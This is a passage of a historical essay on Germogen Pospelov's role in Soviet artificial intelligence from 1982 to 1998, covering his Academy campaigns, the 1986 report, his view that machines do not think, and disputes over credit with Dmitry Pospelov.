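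The evidence that anyone used the planning systems is thin. GRANITE reached a pilot, but there is no account of a ministry relying on it or of it changing a plan. Dmitry writes in his history that early trials of AI methods on such planning problems showed they could have a very considerable effect, but he gives no figures. He cites a 1980 publication by Germogen himself and a volume by the working group that Germogen chaired.

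### Why Pospelov used ordinary computers

Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which began in the early 1980s, also aimed to let people use computers without special training. Dmitry's history compares the intended ease of use to that of household appliances. The Japanese planned to build new machines for this, with hardware designed for logical inference. Pospelov thought that knowledge-based systems were practical on existing general-purpose computers and spent no effort on building special ones. Boris Naumov, another academician, took the same view in 1984–1985, when he drew up a program of work on new generations of computers for the East European academies.

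The history of DILOS supports this choice. Senin acknowledges that LISP made the system less efficient, but LISP also made the design independent of any particular machine, so one man could move part of it from a Soviet computer to an American one in two months. Pospelov may also have had little alternative. The Soviet Union was falling behind in producing even ordinary computers, and a group that waited for special ones might have waited a long time.

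DILOS ran on existing computers, and Senin gives their low capacity as one of two reasons for restricting it to narrow subjects. The other was that nobody yet knew how to organize human knowledge well enough to put it into a computer, and faster hardware would not have solved that. Pospelov did not dismiss specialized hardware altogether, since the working group he chaired from 1985 covered hardware for AI as well as software. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that by the early 1990s specialized AI machines had lost most of their advantage.

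## The campaign for a national AI program and his last years, 1982–1998

By 1982 Pospelov headed the Academy's two AI bodies, and his group at the Computing Center had produced programs. But the field had few specialists, and some senior computer scientists did not think it deserved more of them. Dmitry Pospelov and Vladimir Khoroshevsky recall in a memoir that the Computing Center's director, Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, considered AI an occupation for people who lacked natural intelligence. The memoir was published with Dmitry's history of AI in *History of Computer Science in Russia* (Zakharov, Podlovchenko and Fet, 2003).

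Dorodnitsyn was also the leading figure on a commission through which the academies of the socialist countries cooperated on computing. Soviet, Bulgarian and Polish scientists had repeatedly asked the commission to set up a working group on AI, without success. In 1980, with Bulgarian help, Pospelov overcame Dorodnitsyn's resistance and became chairman of the new group. Its official name mentioned knowledge representation but not AI.

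On 9 September 1982 Pospelov reported on AI research to the Presidium, the Academy's governing body. Kirtchik cites the discussion of this report to show that the Soviet program defined AI as control systems for complex fields that are hard to describe formally, meant to imitate the way people think and work. The 1977 Repino report had made a similar argument, but Pospelov was now addressing a body that could create councils and set priorities. The Presidium does not seem to have acted quickly, since Kirtchik mentions no decision by it on AI before 1986.

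Meanwhile the working group was preparing a survey of knowledge representation. Many contributors had simply described their own systems, often in Russian that was hard to follow. In January 1984 a team of Soviet members took their typewriters to a holiday center at Yaropolets, well away from Moscow, and rewrote the material. The four volumes came out the same year, partly because Pospelov put every kind of pressure he could think of on the publishers. (He could be cautious too. At a meeting on Lake Baikal in 1985, during the Soviet campaign against drinking, he banned alcohol from the banquet. The guests got tea, and the banquet was over in fifteen minutes.)

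The Academy elected Pospelov a full member in 1984, the year he turned seventy. He joined its department of informatics, computer engineering and automation, which soon housed his AI council.

### The 1986 report and what came of it

In 1986 Pospelov went back to the Presidium with a bleak account of Soviet work on new information technologies. He estimated that about 250 people in the country worked on AI. The United States probably had several thousand, in universities and private research centers. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union was falling further behind in computers and software.

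The figure of 250 covers everybody working in the field, so it is not directly comparable with the thirty to thirty-five specialists of 1975, who were only the people able to lead an AI project. If each of those leaders had a team of six or seven, about 250 people were already working in the field in 1975. The field may well have grown after that, but the amount of growth cannot be calculated from these two figures.

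The comparison with the United States is sounder because both figures cover people working in AI, but the result depends on what counts as AI. Soviet researchers in pattern recognition and statistical learning mostly called their work something else. If Pospelov left them out, the gap was smaller than his figures suggest. He was also asking for support, so a low Soviet figure helped his case. Even so, a few hundred more people would not have brought the Soviet total near several thousand.

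On 10 September 1986 the Presidium resolved to turn the AI section of the Council for Cybernetics into a separate Council for Artificial Intelligence. The other AI body, under the Committee on Systems Analysis, became "Semiotics and Cognitology". Kirtchik also gives 1987 as the year the new council was established, so it probably took some months to set up. The change separated AI from cybernetics and brought it closer to the electronics industry and the ministries responsible for computing. These closer ties were useful to Pospelov, who wanted ordinary specialists to use knowledge-based programs at work.

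The campaign also covered training. Pospelov wrote a note on education in AI, which Tseitin (1986) discussed in an article that November. On 15 September 1987 the Presidium gave AI research high priority and recommended that universities reopen the departments of computational linguistics that had closed in Moscow, Novosibirsk, Kiev and other cities. It also recommended a department of cognitive psychology at Moscow State University, large AI conferences and more contacts abroad.

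The Academy's president, the mathematician Gury Marchuk, told the Presidium that AI brought something new to automatic decision making, the requirement that decisions be flexible and agree with common sense. This was a success for both Pospelovs, since Dmitry also reported to the Presidium that year. The practical gain is harder to judge. Kirtchik gives no budget or number of new posts, and a new department of linguistics could do little about the shortage of good computers.

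### An intelligence that "does not exist"

In his 1986 report requesting support, Pospelov told the Academy that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". Kirtchik sees a paradox here, because Pospelov was promoting a field while treating its name as empty.

The year before, he had defined AI as the ability of computers to produce the same results as human creative work, in a book on planning he wrote with Irikov and Kurilov. The Academy could support AI under this definition without believing that machines could think. For example, a factory can use a program's design for a refrigeration plant if the design is sound, whether or not the program thinks.

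His denial that machines think also agreed with what many Soviet scientists and philosophers already believed. They argued mainly that calculation is mechanical and can only rearrange existing patterns, whereas creative work produces new ideas, and that human thinking is social. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, for instance, held that intelligence comes from the activity of generations of people, so nobody could reproduce it by copying the processes of a single brain. Pospelov therefore lost little by the denial, and he removed a familiar objection to his field. But he had said much the same to researchers in 1985, so he probably meant it.

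Not every Soviet scientist would have gone as far as saying "will not exist". The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov argued in a 1961 lecture that a system of very many elements, each doing only arithmetic, can acquire qualitatively new properties. He was very skeptical about the machines of the time but thought scientists could in principle model the human mind.

Members of Pospelov's own program habitually excluded the chess program Kaissa from AI, which also fitted badly with his definition. Mikhail Botvinnik, a chess grandmaster and electrical engineer, was closer to their ideal. He described a master's play as a three-level control system and spent decades on Pioneer, a program meant to reproduce it. Pioneer never became a competitive player, so judged by results, Kaissa had the better claim to be called AI.

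### Testing Pospelov's view

Pospelov's definition is easy to apply to mathematics. If a program answers a question that mathematicians have long failed to answer, and its proof is correct, the result counts as AI because a mathematician who found the proof would have done creative work. The definition is based on the kind of result, whatever method the program used.

Pospelov also wrote in 1985 that the machine has no intellect of its own and that all its apparent creativity is human knowledge "materialized" in it, so a computer chess tournament was really a contest between programmers. This claim has aged less well. It was reasonable for Kaissa, whose programmers had devised its search methods, but it does not fit AlphaZero well. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and a method of learning, and the program improved by playing against itself. In 2017 it played a hundred games against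 Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, and lost none. Its programmers had designed the learning method with great skill, but they had not supplied the chess knowledge it acquired.

A program that proves a new theorem is even harder to reconcile with the claim, because nobody had the proof to put into the machine. A defender of Pospelov could correctly reply that a program trained on human mathematics embodies the knowledge of thousands of mathematicians instead of a few programmers. This is close to Ilyenkov's view of intelligence as the work of generations. But human mathematicians also learn from teachers and books, and we do not usually credit their later proofs to their teachers. Pospelov's claim holds if it means that the machine starts from human knowledge, but not if it means that the machine can only give back what people have put in.

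The proof would be equally valid whether or not such a program thinks. None of the mathematicians in Dneprov's stadium story understood the Portuguese phrase, but no single nerve cell understands Portuguese either. Kolmogorov's remark about large systems allows the whole to have a property that its parts lack. This shows only that a machine could perhaps think. Further theorems will not settle whether machines think, because someone who denies it can accept them all. For the same reason, no theorem can refute Pospelov's "will not exist" if he meant a machine that literally thinks, though he gave no test for that either.

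### The passages from 1991

The Computer Museum quotes several passages by Pospelov from *Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1991 collection, and they are hard to reconcile. In one, he calls a real artificial intellect unrealistic for the foreseeable future and says the computer remains an instrument, like a piano or a violin. In others, he says a genuine machine intellect would need universal procedures for creating its own algorithms, whereas existing programs each solved only one kind of problem. It would also have to act on its environment and experience the reactions, and could not exist purely as a program. A robot would need a compact but comprehensive model of the world.

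There is reason to doubt that one person wrote all these passages, although one person could hold all these views. The collection grew out of Pospelov's second international working group, which ran from 1985 to 1989. According to the memoir that Zakharov and colleagues published, it was meant to include questionnaire interviews with specialists and non-specialists, as well as an averaged forecast by the specialists. Dmitry Pospelov edited the collection with Karl Levitin. A biographer could easily have combined answers by different people or confused the two men named Pospelov.

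Some of the conditions also sound more like Dmitry. In his history of AI, he complains that a computer full of separate game programs is no more intelligent than a library, and describes the search for a universal procedure that followed. In 1969 he wrote that a machine could become better at creative problems only if it contained a model of its external world. The passage that defines AI by results closely matches what Germogen wrote in 1985, and the one about users trapped in a "computer cul-de-sac" fits his campaign for new information technology, so both are probably his. The conditions for machine intellect are not safe evidence that Germogen changed his mind after 1986.

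### The association, his last years and his reputation

Soviet researchers founded a national Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1989. The museum credits Germogen with establishing it, while Tarasov (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, a survey of Dmitry's life and work, calls Dmitry its creator and first president. Both accounts are tributes to their subjects. Kirtchik, who has no such reason to favor either man, confirms that Dmitry became president but does not name a founder. Perhaps Germogen used his standing to get the association approved and Dmitry did most of the organizing, but these accounts are not enough to establish this.

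The campaign had succeeded, but Pospelov had promoted AI largely as a way to manage a planned economy, and by the late 1980s reformers wanted the market to coordinate the economy instead. Kirtchik describes a shift in Soviet AI after 1987, from control systems towards "intelligent systems" as a general information technology. Pospelov's international work was also ending. His working group met for the last time in September 1989 near Baku, which was under curfew. He called for "healthy optimism" and suggested that the members write a textbook next. They never held the meeting planned for the following summer in Kishinev, and three volumes of their second survey remained unpublished.

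Pospelov was a major general, the lowest Soviet general rank, and held seven orders and 24 medals. He received two Orders of the Red Banner and an Order of the Patriotic War during his war service. He later received the Order of Lenin, the Order of the October Revolution, the Order of the Red Banner of Labor and another Order of the Patriotic War, first class. The museum lists this last order among the rewards for his scientific, teaching and organizational work, but it was more likely the anniversary award that Soviet war veterans received in 1985.

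He died in Moscow on 24 November 1998, aged 84, and was buried beside his mother, brother and sister. The museum names several colleagues and pupils who continued his work at the Computing Center, including Khoroshevsky, A. N. Averkin and Igor Germogenovich Pospelov. Igor, whose patronymic suggests that he was Germogen's son, specialized in mathematical modeling and became a corresponding member of the Academy, according to mathnet.ru's *Pospelov, Igor Germogenovich*. The museum also lists Dmitry, who is unlikely to have been a pupil because he had his own laboratory at the Computing Center six years before Germogen took charge of one there.

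The museum calls Germogen the founder of the Soviet scientific school of AI, and Tarasov calls Dmitry the father of AI in the USSR and Russia. If a scientific school means a group of researchers with a common approach, Dmitry has the stronger claim. He originated situational control, the approach most closely associated with Soviet AI, in the 1960s, when Germogen was still known for automatic control. Germogen's claim rests on the councils, the working groups and the Presidium's decisions. Kirtchik is more exact, describing Germogen as the main force behind the field's institutions and Dmitry as its recognized intellectual leader.

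Both titles also depend on a narrow definition of Soviet AI. Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked outside Germogen's council and section, and their theory of learning from data is closer than situational control to the methods behind the AI of 2026.
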